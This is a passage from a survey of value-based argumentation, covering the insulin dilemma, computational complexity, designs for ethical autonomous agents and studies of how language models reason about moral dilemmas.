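With ε, a modeller can mark Hal's taking of the insulin as demoting Carla's property, which gives another argument:

A15: Hal should not take the insulin, because it belongs to Carla and she has not agreed. Value: property.

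A15 attacks every argument in which Hal takes the insulin, but its effect on q3 depends on whether Hal still infringes Carla's property rights if he pays. On the reading Bench-Capon used in *Agreeing to Differ*, he does not. Payment then answers A15, and property becomes a further reason for paying, which conflicts with A5 and A12. On another reading, closer to Christie's, Hal infringes those rights by taking the insulin without the owner's consent, and paying later cannot change that.

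The table shows the verdicts in q3 after each change. L stands for life, F for freedom, P for property and R for redress, and each ranking treats the two people equally.

| Model | Ranking | May Hal take the insulin? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| as published | L > F | yes | optional |
| A1 also attacks A2 | L > F | yes | optional |
| record of the taking, no new value | L > F | yes | optional |
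| record and redress | L > R > F | yes | yes |
| record and redress | L > F > R | yes | optional |
| property; payment answers A15 | L > P > F or P > L > F | yes | yes |
| property; payment answers A15 | L > F > P | yes | optional |
| property; payment does not answer A15 | L > P | yes | optional |
| property; payment does not answer A15 | P > L | no | does not arise |

If payment answers A15 and property ranks above freedom, Hal must pay whether life or property comes first. This resembles the agreement between the two audiences in Bench-Capon's six-argument analysis. In q1, where Hal has no money, an audience that puts life first lets him take the insulin, but one that puts property first does not, because he cannot defeat A15 by paying.

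Someone may object that people should not be free to rank a prohibition on theft as they please. *Taking the Long View* provides for this with an *undercutter*, an argument that a reason of the usual kind doesn't support the action in this case. If "this would be theft" undercuts A1, then A1 fails for every audience, however highly it ranks Hal's life, until someone defeats the undercutter, for example by establishing an exception for necessity. Atkinson and Bench-Capon doubt whether it is always, or even ever, desirable to put a rule beyond preference in this way. But an undercutter suits the objection that Hal would be stealing, because that objection is about whether the rule has an exception for necessity, not how much his life is worth.

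### Arguments with two values

A VAF assigns one value to each argument, but A3 and A5 have two each. The published evaluation handles this informally, and a further recalculation shows how much the verdict depends on that treatment.

The obvious repair is to divide each argument in two. A3 becomes two arguments for paying, one based on Carla's life and one on her money. A5 becomes two arguments for letting her buy the insulin, one based on her life and one on Hal's money. The two arguments based on Carla's life now attack each other, and because they share a value, both attacks succeed for every audience. In the published verdicts on q3, a noble Hal pays and a self-interested one doesn't. After the division, payment is optional for both, and for a sacrificial Hal too. Only the selfish Hal gets a definite answer. He ranks his money above Carla's life, so A12 defeats both arguments for paying.

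The modeller could instead drop Carla's life from A3 and A5, because she survives under either plan. Each argument then has one value, her money for A3 and Hal's for A5. But under equal treatment, A12 defeats A3, because Hal's money ranks equally with A3's only remaining value, and A7 defeats A5 in the same way. The audience then has a reason for Hal to keep his money and a reason for Carla to keep hers, but no argument for anyone to replace the insulin she needs to live.

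The published result requires Carla's life to count when A12 attacks A3 but not when A5 does. This is reasonable, because the comparison should cover whatever differs between the outcomes of the two plans. A12 leaves open whether Carla will buy insulin, so her life may be at stake, while A5 includes her buying it. But a program given only a graph with a value on each argument cannot apply this rule, because the rule depends on outcomes.

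### Degrees and sums

In a footnote to the 2014 revision, Atkinson and Bench-Capon remark that the valuation function could return a number and not just the direction of a change. Their journal article *States, goals and values* (2016) instead uses thresholds and distinguishes *maximisers*, who always want more of something, from *satisficers*, who stop caring about more once they have enough.

They apply this to people deciding how many hours to work. Suppose someone earns 10 an hour for eight hours and wants at least 80 a day and at least 15 hours free. She turns down a ninth hour because she already has enough money. If her employer cuts the rate to 9, eight hours bring in only 72. A ninth hour brings her to 81 and still leaves 15 hours free, so she accepts. Some workers may therefore do more overtime at a lower rate, even though their ranking of money and leisure has not changed.

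Thresholds would also improve the treatment of q3. Suppose losing money demotes a person's freedom only if it leaves them with less than they need. If Carla is a billionaire and Hal is nearly broke, buying insulin would not demote her freedom, but paying for it would demote his. Equal treatment then favours letting Carla buy it, or having Hal pay if he is the rich one. This captures part of Christie's point that the moral debt may depend on what each person has, though it would not satisfy anyone who thinks Hal owes a billionaire the same compensation he would owe anyone else.

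The same article allows an audience to put avoiding losses ahead of making gains, as psychologists have found people tend to do. This makes little difference in Hal's case, since nearly every mark in the insulin model is a loss.

Thresholds do not let a VAF add reasons together. Suppose an audience ranks Hal's money above each of Carla's money, time and peace of mind, and she loses a little of all three if he doesn't pay. Each loss gives an argument that attacks A12, and each attack fails on its own. The audience may still think that the three losses together outweigh the price of some insulin, but a VAF cannot represent that judgement.

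A modeller could combine the three arguments into one, but the audience would then have to rank sets of values as well as single values. Four values form 15 non-empty sets, and ten form 1,023. A ranking of the single values doesn't determine a ranking of the sets. Luo and colleagues call this the order-lifting problem and write that no approach to it is "ultimately 'correct'". Their method avoids the problem by comparing arguments about single values, so it doesn't add up reasons either.

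Numbers would solve the problem, because a program can add them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon avoid them mainly because people can question an argument, while theories based on utility often take the numbers as given. They point out that a verdict without reasons is of no practical use, especially in law. This is a good reason to keep the arguments but a weaker one for excluding numbers, since a program could list each reason with its weight and let people dispute both. With the Liverpool method, nobody has to defend a claim such as that Carla's peace of mind is worth a third of Hal's money. But anyone deciding whether several small harms justify a larger one makes some judgement of this kind anyway.

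### Arguing about the ranking

A VAF takes the audience's ranking as given, so nobody can argue within the graph that the ranking is wrong. Sanjay Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks make room for that dispute by letting arguments attack attacks. The framework is a triple ⟨Args, R, D⟩, where Args is a set of arguments, R contains attacks between arguments, and D contains attacks by arguments on members of R. If one argument attacks A's attack on B and another attacks B's attack on A, the two express opposite preferences, and the definition requires them to attack each other.

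In q0, A1 and A2 attack each other. The preference "Hal's life comes first" would cancel A2's attack on A1, and "Carla's life comes first" would cancel A1's attack on A2. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue for equal treatment because nobody knows in advance who will lose the insulin. Their argument could be added to the graph as an attack on both preferences. If it succeeds, the mutual attack remains and taking the insulin is optional. In their original method, they applied this reasoning outside the graph, when they chose which value order to call morally correct.

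Oren uses Modgil's framework to find gaps and contradictions in people's preferences. In his example, a woman can visit her ill mother in hospital or go to work, and her boss can fire her or not. She wants to see her mother and to keep her job. The boss wants the work done, and has a duty not to fire her but permission to do so if she stays away. At first, several courses of action remain. If she puts her mother before her job, only one remains, in which she visits the hospital and keeps her job. Oren calls this result odd and traces it to a preference missing from the model, that the boss would rather fire her than keep her on if she stays away. Once he adds that preference, she visits her mother and loses her job.

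The method requires everyone to agree on the best sequence of actions, because Oren merges individual preferences into a global one. If those preferences conflict, there may be no acceptable sequence. The method is therefore useful for showing that Hal and Carla disagree about who should pay in q3, but they have to settle the disagreement themselves.

### The cost of checking every ranking

A computer can easily find one audience's preferred extension, because the number of passes that EXTEND makes grows no faster than the number of arguments. Claims about all audiences, such as that an argument is objectively acceptable, are harder to check. If the modeller adds two values to the existing four, one for each person's property, the number of strict rankings rises from 24 to 720, or to 4,683 if values may tie.

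A clever program need not try every ranking, but no known method is fast in every case. Two standard results explain why:

- Deciding whether an argument is acceptable under *at least one* strict ranking is NP-complete. Anyone who is given a suitable ranking can check it quickly with EXTEND, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.
- Deciding whether an argument is acceptable under *every* strict ranking is coNP-complete. Here a single ranking under which the argument fails is quick to check, but it may be hard to establish that none exists.

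The proof of the first result turns a well-known logic puzzle into a VAF. The puzzle is to find a way of making a list of conditions, such as "p is true or q is false", all true together. Each letter gets two arguments, "true" and "false", which attack each other and each have a value that no other argument shares. Ranking those two values amounts to choosing whether the letter is true. Each condition also gets an argument, which is attacked by the "true" and "false" arguments that would satisfy the condition. All the condition arguments attack one last argument, x, and have the same value as x.

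An audience accepts x only if its choices defeat every condition argument and so solve the puzzle. Conversely, if the puzzle has a solution, an audience that ranks the values to match it and puts the value of x last will accept x. A fast general method for VAFs would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The proof of the second result adds an argument y that has the same value as x and that only x attacks. Every audience accepts y exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

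These results describe the worst case, and they don't prevent an analysis of Hal's case, where a person can check the rankings by hand. Larger cases may become too large to compute for a different reason. Oren creates an argument for each possible sequence of joint actions, and he warns that the number can grow exponentially, which makes the approach practical only for small models. If two people each have two choices at every step, there are 4 sequences after one step and more than a million after ten. Since any two sequences exclude each other, the graph would then need about 550 billion pairs of mutual attacks before any values were compared.

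## Building the method into autonomous agents

A software agent is a program that chooses actions without waiting for instructions. Hal could argue about the insulin with Carla, a court or himself, but an agent has to reach a verdict and act on it. Suppose a robot looks after Hal, finds that he has lost his insulin, and knows that Carla keeps some next door. The robot needs five things to decide by the Liverpool method whether to fetch Carla's insulin.

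| What the robot needs | In Hal's case | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A transition model | the states, the joint actions and their results | the designer, in advance |
| Beliefs about the present state | whether Hal has money, and whether Carla does | the robot, from sensors, records and what people tell it |
| Expectations of other people | whether Carla will buy more insulin | the robot, from norms and past behaviour |
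| Values | life, freedom and perhaps property | the designer |
| A value order | whether Carla's life counts as much as Hal's | the designer, or people whom the designer consults |

Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, calls an agent of this kind *weakly ethical*. It behaves in a way that people would consider ethical in a human, but its ethical views are its designer's. The idea adapts Marvin Minsky's definition of artificial intelligence, under which an activity counts as intelligent if people would call it intelligent when a person did it. This lets Bench-Capon set aside whether a machine can have motives or follow a moral law for its own sake. He thought strongly ethical agents might be a long way off, but people already needed agents that behave acceptably.

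This division of labour also determines who is accountable for a bad decision. If Hal's robot lets Carla die to save Hal's money, it may have applied the selfish order correctly, in which case whoever chose that order is accountable.

### The ant and the grasshopper

The article, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2020, compares three ways of designing a weakly ethical agent. The designer can give it rules to follow, a measure of good consequences to maximise, or a virtuous ranking of values. Bench-Capon tries all three on a model that fits both Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper and the parable of the Prodigal Son. In summer, each agent works or plays. Work is unpleasant but produces more food than the worker needs for the winter. An agent that played has no food in winter and must ask a worker for some. The worker can give away its surplus and still survive,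 as the father in the parable does. It can also refuse, as Aesop's ant does, and enjoy a feast, but then the other agent dies.

The rule-following agent is the easiest to build. The designer forbids playing in summer and giving food to idlers in winter, and enforces both rules by deleting the forbidden transitions from the agent's model. The agent then has to comply because its model contains no way to break the rules.

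An agent that maximises good consequences needs a function to score outcomes and a procedure for looking ahead, like a chess program. If it looks only one step ahead, it will favour play, because play is pleasant. An agent that looks further finds that both agents die if both play, and that a lone player survives only if the worker gives up its feast. A prudent agent therefore works, unless it cares much more about pleasure than about life. In winter, feeding the grasshopper would save her life. But Bench-Capon cites simulations in which norms collapse if nobody punishes violations, so refusing may do more good over many years. He suggests tolerating one or two offences first, which can lead to useful arrangements such as taking turns to work.

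He knew of few if any agents based on virtue ethics, which judges an action by the character it displays, so he proposed one that uses the Liverpool method but requires the value order to express virtues and contain no vices. An agent that plays in summer is irresponsible if it ignores the winter, imprudent if it risks starving, and selfish if it relies on someone else's surplus. In winter, whether an agent should share its food depends on why the other agent has none. Refusing an idler is just, but refusing someone who played under an agreement to take turns would break a promise.

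All three designs recommend working in summer and eventually refusing food to a persistent idler. Their agreement is weak evidence for any of them, because a designer who knows the story can adjust the rules, scores or virtues until the answers look right. The designs differ more in situations the designer did not foresee. Bench-Capon recommends rules for small, closed systems, such as an electronic marketplace that offers its users only legal moves. He recommends maximising for larger problems that are as well defined as chess, and value-based argumentation for situations a designer cannot fully describe in advance.

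### Human needs as a basis for the ranking

The designer of a virtue-based agent has to defend its value order. Preferring a short, pleasant life to a long, dull one is not obviously immoral, and Bench-Capon remarks that nobody thought the worse of Achilles for choosing glory and an early death. He therefore proposes something less personal than values, Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. Its levels, from 1 to 5, are bodily needs such as food and sleep, safety (including law and order), love and belonging, esteem, and self-fulfilment. People should satisfy the lower levels before the higher ones. Food is at level 1 and solitary play at level 5, or at best level 4, so the ant is right to work. A program doesn't need food, but it should respect the needs of the people around it.

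The hierarchy also defines virtue and vice. An agent is selfish if it puts its own need above someone else's more basic need, and altruistic if it puts the other person's more basic need first. It is sacrificial if it puts someone else's need above a more basic need of its own. When two needs are at the same level, Bench-Capon considers it normal to put oneself first.

These definitions settle part of Hal's case. Life is at level 1, and money presumably serves needs at level 2 and above, so Hal is selfish if he keeps his money while Carla dies. But if neither of them has money, their level 1 needs conflict. Hal may then put himself first and take the insulin, although he should leave it under the order that treats both people equally. Yet Bench-Capon also writes that people may risk their own welfare but not endanger others, which would forbid Hal to take it. The hierarchy provides no way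 to choose between these two principles.

Maslow's theory describes what motivates people, which does not show that they *ought* to rank their needs in the same order. Achilles put esteem above life, so his choice would be wrong if the hierarchy were a moral ranking, yet Bench-Capon declines to criticise it. An order among one person's needs also does not determine how to weigh them against another person's.

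Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, encounter this problem when they try to justify refusing food to the grasshopper. The ant's feast serves belonging, at level 3, while the grasshopper's need for food is at level 1. They concede that this "complicates matters", but then consider only the ant's needs. The ant has enough to eat. Punishing idlers serves law and order, at level 2, whereas kindness to a friend or relative serves belonging, at level 3, so the ant should refuse. This argument succeeds only because it leaves out the grasshopper's hunger. Hal could leave out Carla's life in the same way by considering only his own needs.

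The hierarchy is more convincing as one argument among others, which is how Bench-Capon and Modgil represent it. They use Modgil's extended frameworks, in which the argument from Maslow supports ranking life above play, but other arguments can block it. For example, a society may excuse storytellers, priests or builders from growing food because they help to hold the community together. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that in such cases the society is not using Maslow's hierarchy to decide.

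### A grasshopper with a gun

Bench-Capon bases his example of an unforeseen situation on *The Magnificent Seven*, a film in which bandits plunder a village's harvest every year. In his example, the grasshopper has a gun and demands food. According to the ant's model, if the ant refuses, it will feast and the grasshopper will die. The ant considers every argument it can derive from this model and decides to refuse, and the grasshopper shoots it. A different ranking might have led the ant to give her the food, but the ant could not have foreseen the danger under any ranking, because its model contains no transition in which refusing leads to its own death.

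An agent that maximises good consequences would make the same mistake, since it searches the same model. A rule-following ant would have done nothing wrong by its own standard, and Bench-Capon calls it a martyr. A person would see the gun and reconsider. In 2019 Bench-Capon considered this adaptability hard to build into software, though language models have since made it easier for a program to take in a fact its designer never listed.

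Bench-Capon's remedy is to let the agent accept arguments that it could not derive from its own model. The grasshopper can tell the ant that it will die if it refuses to feed her. This argument appeals to the ant's life, so an ant that ranks its own life above feasting and justice will give her the food. If the ant thinks she is bluffing and refuses, he would call it foolish but not unethical.

Other designs could use the same remedy. An agent that maximises good consequences could add the grasshopper's warning to its model and search again. The value-based agent has the practical advantage that someone can add an argument to its graph without rebuilding the model, as long as the argument appeals to a value already on its list.

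Bench-Capon acknowledges that this approach leaves agents open to deceit and threats. A grasshopper with a toy gun can make the same argument as one with a real gun, and programs can now write plausible arguments in large numbers. If the ant believes the false threat, the grasshopper gets the food and escapes the punishment that was supposed to keep everyone working, which gives other idlers a reason to copy her.

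Hal's robot is vulnerable to a less dramatic lie. Suppose that Hal has no money, the robot treats both people equally, and someone tells it that Carla has no money either. If the robot believes this, it leaves the insulin and Hal dies, even though Carla could easily have bought more. Bench-Capon would have the agent assess such claims before choosing an action, considering how trustworthy the speaker is, how likely the claim is in itself, and whether there is other evidence for it. This is sensible, but much of the moral quality of the decision then depends on a judgement of probability made outside the argumentation framework.

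### Breaking a rule for the sake of its purpose

The rule-following agent cannot break a rule even when it should, because its forbidden transitions have been deleted. Bench-Capon and Modgil object that this treats "should not" as "cannot". According to Ceci and Bianculli's *Beyond the Digital Judge*, Bench-Capon and Modgil also hold that people do not expect a genuinely moral reasoner to obey without reflection. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, so obeying a rule will sometimes defeat its purpose.

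Traffic law is one of their examples, with progress and safety as the values. British drivers have to keep to the left. Suppose that a broken-down van blocks the left lane. The driver behind it can stop, cross to the right or mount the pavement:

- If another car is approaching, crossing to the right gets the driver past the van only if the other car gives way. Otherwise they may collide. Stopping costs progress but endangers nobody, so a driver who ranks safety first stops.
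- If the road is clear, crossing is safe. The driver would gain nothing by waiting behind the van, and should cross.
- Mounting the pavement would also get the driver past the van, but might injure pedestrians, so it is a worse way of breaking the rule.

The values therefore help the driver decide both whether to break the rule and how. In the graph, Bench-Capon and Modgil represent a norm as an argument that attacks the forbidden action. An exception attacks that attack, which leaves the agent free to decide by its values.

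An agent that can do this is less predictable. This is a serious objection because, as Bench-Capon points out, norms exist partly to let people anticipate each other's behaviour. Without norms, each driver would have to work out what every other driver would do, which requires knowing how the others rank their values. The approaching driver cannot tell whether the driver behind the van puts safety or progress first.

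One solution is to publish the justified violations as exceptions that everyone can learn. But exceptions can grow, as another example from Bench-Capon and Modgil shows. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed a warrantless search of a car suspected of carrying contraband, because the car could leave the jurisdiction before the officers obtained a warrant. Later decisions upheld searches of cars in a commercial garage and at a police station, where the police were much less likely to lose the car. The courts now seem to justify the exception on the grounds that people expect less privacy in a car. Someone who knew only the original reason would have predicted these later decisions wrongly.

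Whether an agent breaks rules for good reasons also depends on how it ranks its values. Ceci and Bianculli describe a doctor who openly helps patients to die where the law forbids it, and a cryptocurrency firm that knowingly handles payments for ransomware gangs to gain clients. The doctor may be moved by compassion and the firm by profit, but each puts some value above obedience to the law, so a framework that accepts any ranking justifies both. A household robot would be safer if it could break rules only for a few stated values, such as protecting life, and had to report each violation. These limits would make the robot more predictable, but they would bring back some of the rigidity that Bench-Capon and Modgil want to avoid.

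### Explaining a decision

Ceci and Bianculli observe that people often choose an action first and then adopt an interpretation of the law that permits it. The reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that moved them. An agent built by the Liverpool method can report the arguments and preferences that produced its decision, which Bench-Capon considers an important advantage. A rule-following agent can report only that it obeyed its rules, an excuse he compares with that of a tax avoider who has done nothing illegal. An agent that maximises good consequences can report its model, scores and search procedure, but the preference that mattered may be hard to find in a complicated scoring function.

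His example is a program that plays chess for a team. It can force a draw by repeating moves, or it can play on, which loses against the best replies but could win if the opponent makes a mistake. A program designed to consider only its own game takes the draw, even though the team needs a win. With a value-based program, someone can add the team's need as an argument for playing on. If the program still takes the draw, it must rank its own record above the team's result, and its explanation will show this.

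But such an explanation contains only what is in the graph. The ant that was shot could have fully explained its reasoning without mentioning the gun. The explanation also depends on how the designer labelled the actions. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that refusing food seems hard-hearted if the ant prefers its own pleasure to the grasshopper's life, but can even seem virtuous if it prefers justice to mercy. In both cases the ant refuses and the grasshopper dies, so a listener would also need to know what happened to her to judge the explanation.

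Bench-Capon expects people to understand and evaluate such explanations better than those from the other designs. This is plausible, because people already excuse and criticise each other by referring to their priorities, but he supports it with examples rather than an experiment.

Arguments can also help explain an agent that wasn't built on argumentation. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) make explicit the implicit knowledge of an agent based on machine learning, and use it to justify and explain the agent's decisions. Such an explanation is a reconstruction, so someone has to check that it matches how the agent decides.

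### Whose ranking should the agent use?

Hal, Carla, the robot's manufacturer and the state all have an interest in what Hal's robot does, and they may rank values differently. Ceci and Bianculli follow Bart Verheij, a researcher in AI and law, in holding that ethical decisions depend on law, context and values. If context matters, the ranking can change with the situation. A family might want privacy to come first on an ordinary day and safety to come first during a fire. But someone still has to decide which ranking applies in which situation.

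*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a "moral council" inside the machine. Each stakeholder has an avatar, a program that supplies norms and arguments on the stakeholder's behalf. If the stakeholders all agree that some available action is ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise, it evaluates their arguments. The proposal aims to avoid settling disagreements by majority vote or by always putting the law above the other stakeholders.

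Their example is a house with internal cameras that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. There are five arguments:

- The parents want the house to alert them and leave the police out of it. Their values are health, responsibility and autonomy.
- The law forbids marijuana and requires the house to alert the police. Its values are health and legality.
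- The manufacturer wants to do good to its customers and protect their privacy, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it.
- The child argues that medical use is not illegal behaviour.
- The house observes that the use is recreational.

The house's observation defeats the child's argument. Two preferred extensions remain, one supporting a call to the police and the other containing the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments against it. Liao and colleagues, unlike Bench-Capon, find the extensions without using values and then choose the one with the better set of values. Their example ranks the values, from highest to lowest, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of customers, and health.

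The result depends on how one compares the sets of values. Under the democratic principle, a set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality ranks above everything on the other side, so the house calls the police. Under the elitist principle, a set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some one value in the other set. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie and the comparison doesn't determine what the house should do.

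The ranking, which Liao and colleagues assume as given, matters just as much. The council makes the disagreement explicit, but whoever sets the ranking decides the outcome. If responsibility and legality swap places, the democratic principle favours the parents and the manufacturer, and the house does not call the police. Only the law's argument appeals to legality, so ranking legality first gives the law priority in this dispute, although Liao and colleagues did not want the law to win automatically.

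*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a procedure for Jiminy that postpones this choice:

1. Jiminy considers how the stakeholders' arguments relate to each other, which may already resolve the dilemma.
2. If it does not, Jiminy combines their norms. In the smart house, the manufacturer's norm allows reports that the law requires, so once Jiminy combines it with the law, the manufacturer no longer has an objection to calling the police.
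3. If the conflict remains, Jiminy applies rules that specify which stakeholder takes priority in which context.

This is better than applying one ranking to everything, because some conflicts will disappear before any stakeholder has to take priority. But the conflicts that remain are likely to be the hardest, and someone must write the priority rules for them in advance, because the agent may have to act before the stakeholders can discuss the case.

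If Hal's robot followed a rule that gave its owner priority, it would favour Hal over Carla, who did not buy the robot and never agreed to the rule. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue for equal treatment on the grounds that nobody knows in advance who will lose the insulin. Applied here, that argument would give Carla a say in how other people's robots treat her.

These proposals are still some way from ordinary use. Ceci and Bianculli write that value-based argumentation "is not adopted in practical applications", where designers tend to assume that agents will obey every applicable rule. They add that its use for moral choices has not gone beyond theoretical research. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu use Jiminy to illustrate a vision of robots that make moral decisions, and leave "real-world" dialogue to future work. The 2026 description of Jiminy suggests only that argumentation may make an agent's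 decisions easier to explain. Researchers could test this by showing people the explanations and measuring whether they can predict the agent's next decision, or notice that its model omits something as important as a gun.

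## Language models as writers and critics of moral arguments

The Liverpool method calculates verdicts from a transition table, a list of values and a set of arguments. People write the table and the list, and in the published analyses they also wrote the arguments. Language models can now do much of this writing. From one paragraph about Hal, a model can write arguments about his survival, Carla's property and the danger to her. It can also question those arguments, label them with values and rank the values. Researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether models can argue and answer objections than whether they can supply a complete graph of the arguments or a ranking of values that anyone should rely on.

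### Stealing a drug to save a life

Of the dilemmas tested on language models, the most similar to the insulin case is the Heinz dilemma, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used to study moral development. Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that would save his dying wife, because the druggist charges more than he can pay. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, gave the dilemma to eight models, which in the revised version of the paper include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. After they pressed any model that avoided a decision, all eight judged the theft justified.

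The models gave different reasons. GPT-5 put life above property, Grok 4 cited urgent need and the failure of institutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed the theft as an emergency exception but not as a general permission. Perplexity's model cited Heinz's compassionate motive, which would more naturally excuse a wrong act than justify it. In a value-based graph these would be separate arguments. An objection could defeat one without defeating the others, so the eight models might disagree about Hal even though they agree about Heinz.

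Neuman and colleagues attribute the unanimity partly to the wording of the story, in which the price is exploitative, the drug is sure to work, and Heinz has tried every lawful alternative. The druggist doesn't need the drug to stay alive, so the story resembles the variant in which Carla is a pharmacist. In that variant, an audience that ranks life first also lets Hal take the insulin. The researchers suggest changing the story so that the theft harms other patients, which is the objection Bench-Capon added to the pharmacist case. They also warn that models may repeat familiar summaries of well-known dilemmas like this one.

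The test did not cover compensation. In Kohlberg's story Heinz offers to pay later and the druggist refuses, so it would have been easy to ask whether Heinz still owes the money once he has taken the drug. The newer experiments described below use other cases, such as everyday quarrels and crashes involving self-driving cars, and none scores answers about compensation. They therefore do not show whether a model would separate Hal's justification for taking the insulin from his debt, as Coleman did.

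### Asking for reasons, values and a ranking

If a model reasons poorly about a dilemma, a more detailed prompt may help. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with 12 open models and four collections of moral questions that already had labelled answers. They compared three prompts with a request for the answer alone:

- Asking the model to reason before answering raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.
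- Asking it to reason with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten universal values and care ethics, a theory centred on empathy and duties within relationships, raised accuracy by 3.7 points.
- Asking it to derive the answer from first principles raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

Naming values therefore scored only a tenth of a point higher than plain reasoning. The researchers had also chosen this pairing of values and theory because it scored best of those they tried on two of the models and the same four collections. They contradict themselves on whether small or large models gain more from structured prompts.

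These figures measure how often the final answer matched the label. They don't show whether a model can attach the right value to each argument, as a value-based framework requires. The insulin case also has no agreed answer to score a model against.

Language models readily rank values when asked. Neuman and colleagues had eight models rank five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. All eight put care and fairness in the first two places and purity last, and five gave identical rankings. But these rankings would not settle Hal's case, because care is a reason to protect both Hal and Carla. In q0, where neither has money, an audience has to decide whether his life outranks hers.

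The ranking also predicts the models' choices poorly. Seven of the eight would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Only Gemini would push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the death toll would be the same; six refused, and Mistral declined to choose in either case. Either most of these models apply a principle about direct killing that the ranking leaves out, or the ranking reflects how they describe morality rather than how they choose.

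### Asking critical questions and answering them

A critical question gives a model a more definite task than looking for objections in general. For example, a model can apply the question of whether an action demotes another value by asking whether Carla will have any insulin left. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) introduces a test of this skill based on about 5,000 hand-annotated questions. Eleven models attempted it without worked examples, and their results left "substantial room for improvement". *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning system in a shared task on the same problem. Its prompts listed the argument schemes in a text, along with definitions and template questions for them, so the system still relied on the work of people like Walton.

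In the Liverpool method, a question becomes an attack only if it receives an unfavourable answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well models answer, using nine models and 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable action. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test reads a dilemma and gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning that came before the verdict from the justification that accompanies it.
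2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main argument scheme in each, normally from a list of thirteen of Walton's, and adapts the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model under test answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately judge whether the claims in the answers are reasonable to believe, bear on the conclusion and give enough reason to accept it. They also score the defence as a whole.

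This produced 6,778 scores. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed any criterion, and people resolved the disagreements. Overall, 18.2% of the scores recorded a failure, but most of these failures came from two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its scores and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the other seven models ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%.

Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme, accounting for about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications. Much like Atkinson's scheme, it connects an action to a goal and a value. Models therefore tend to produce arguments in roughly the form that the Liverpool method requires, even without instructions.

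Most failing answers gave too little reason for their conclusion, and this was associated with hedging. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of the scores. More often, they weakened a claim after a question challenged it. Such a change can be justified. For example, a model might say that Hal should take the insulin and, when asked about side effects, add that he should not if Carla is too poor to replace it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon made the same qualification when they separated q0 from q1. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasion.

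Both judges were among the nine models tested. GPT-5.4 marked Claude's defences as failures about as often as Claude did, so self-judgement does not explain Claude's poor result. But GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, and a third judge from another developer would have made that result more convincing.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can defend its verdict, because two models could answer every question well and still give opposite verdicts on whether Hal should pay.

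### Verdicts that change with the telling

A verdict on Hal should depend on what he did and what Carla stands to lose, not on who tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to keep the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The researchers also changed the instructions without changing the posts.

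| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| nothing; three runs did not all agree | 8.3% |
| a trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| a remark added to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| the point of view | 24.3% |
| explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| no instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

The trivial edits made no more difference than running the same text again. Changing the point of view made more difference, and a neutral third-person account changed more verdicts than a first-person one. The last row somewhat overstates the instability, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice, and two people doing the same classification agreed on only 66.1% of a sample.

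Some remarks had the opposite of their intended effect. When a narrator added "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models blamed the narrator slightly more often. This may not be an error, since a person might also find the remark defensive. A change of verdict is harder to defend when only the narration has changed.

These four models are no longer current, so their exact rates may not apply to newer ones. But in this study, four models designed to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

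Verdicts that blamed the other party were the most stable, while verdicts that no one was at fault were among the least stable. Verdicts on the insulin case would plausibly be unstable too, since Hal lost his insulin by accident and Carla did nothing. A model might well respond differently to "I needed insulin to live" than to "a man entered a woman's house while she was out".

In the Liverpool method, the narrator has no influence once the transition table is complete. But if a language model builds the table from a story, the dangers or values it includes may depend on how the narrator tells the story. A cautious user could give the model several versions of the story and examine any argument that only some versions produce.

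### Training a model to argue well

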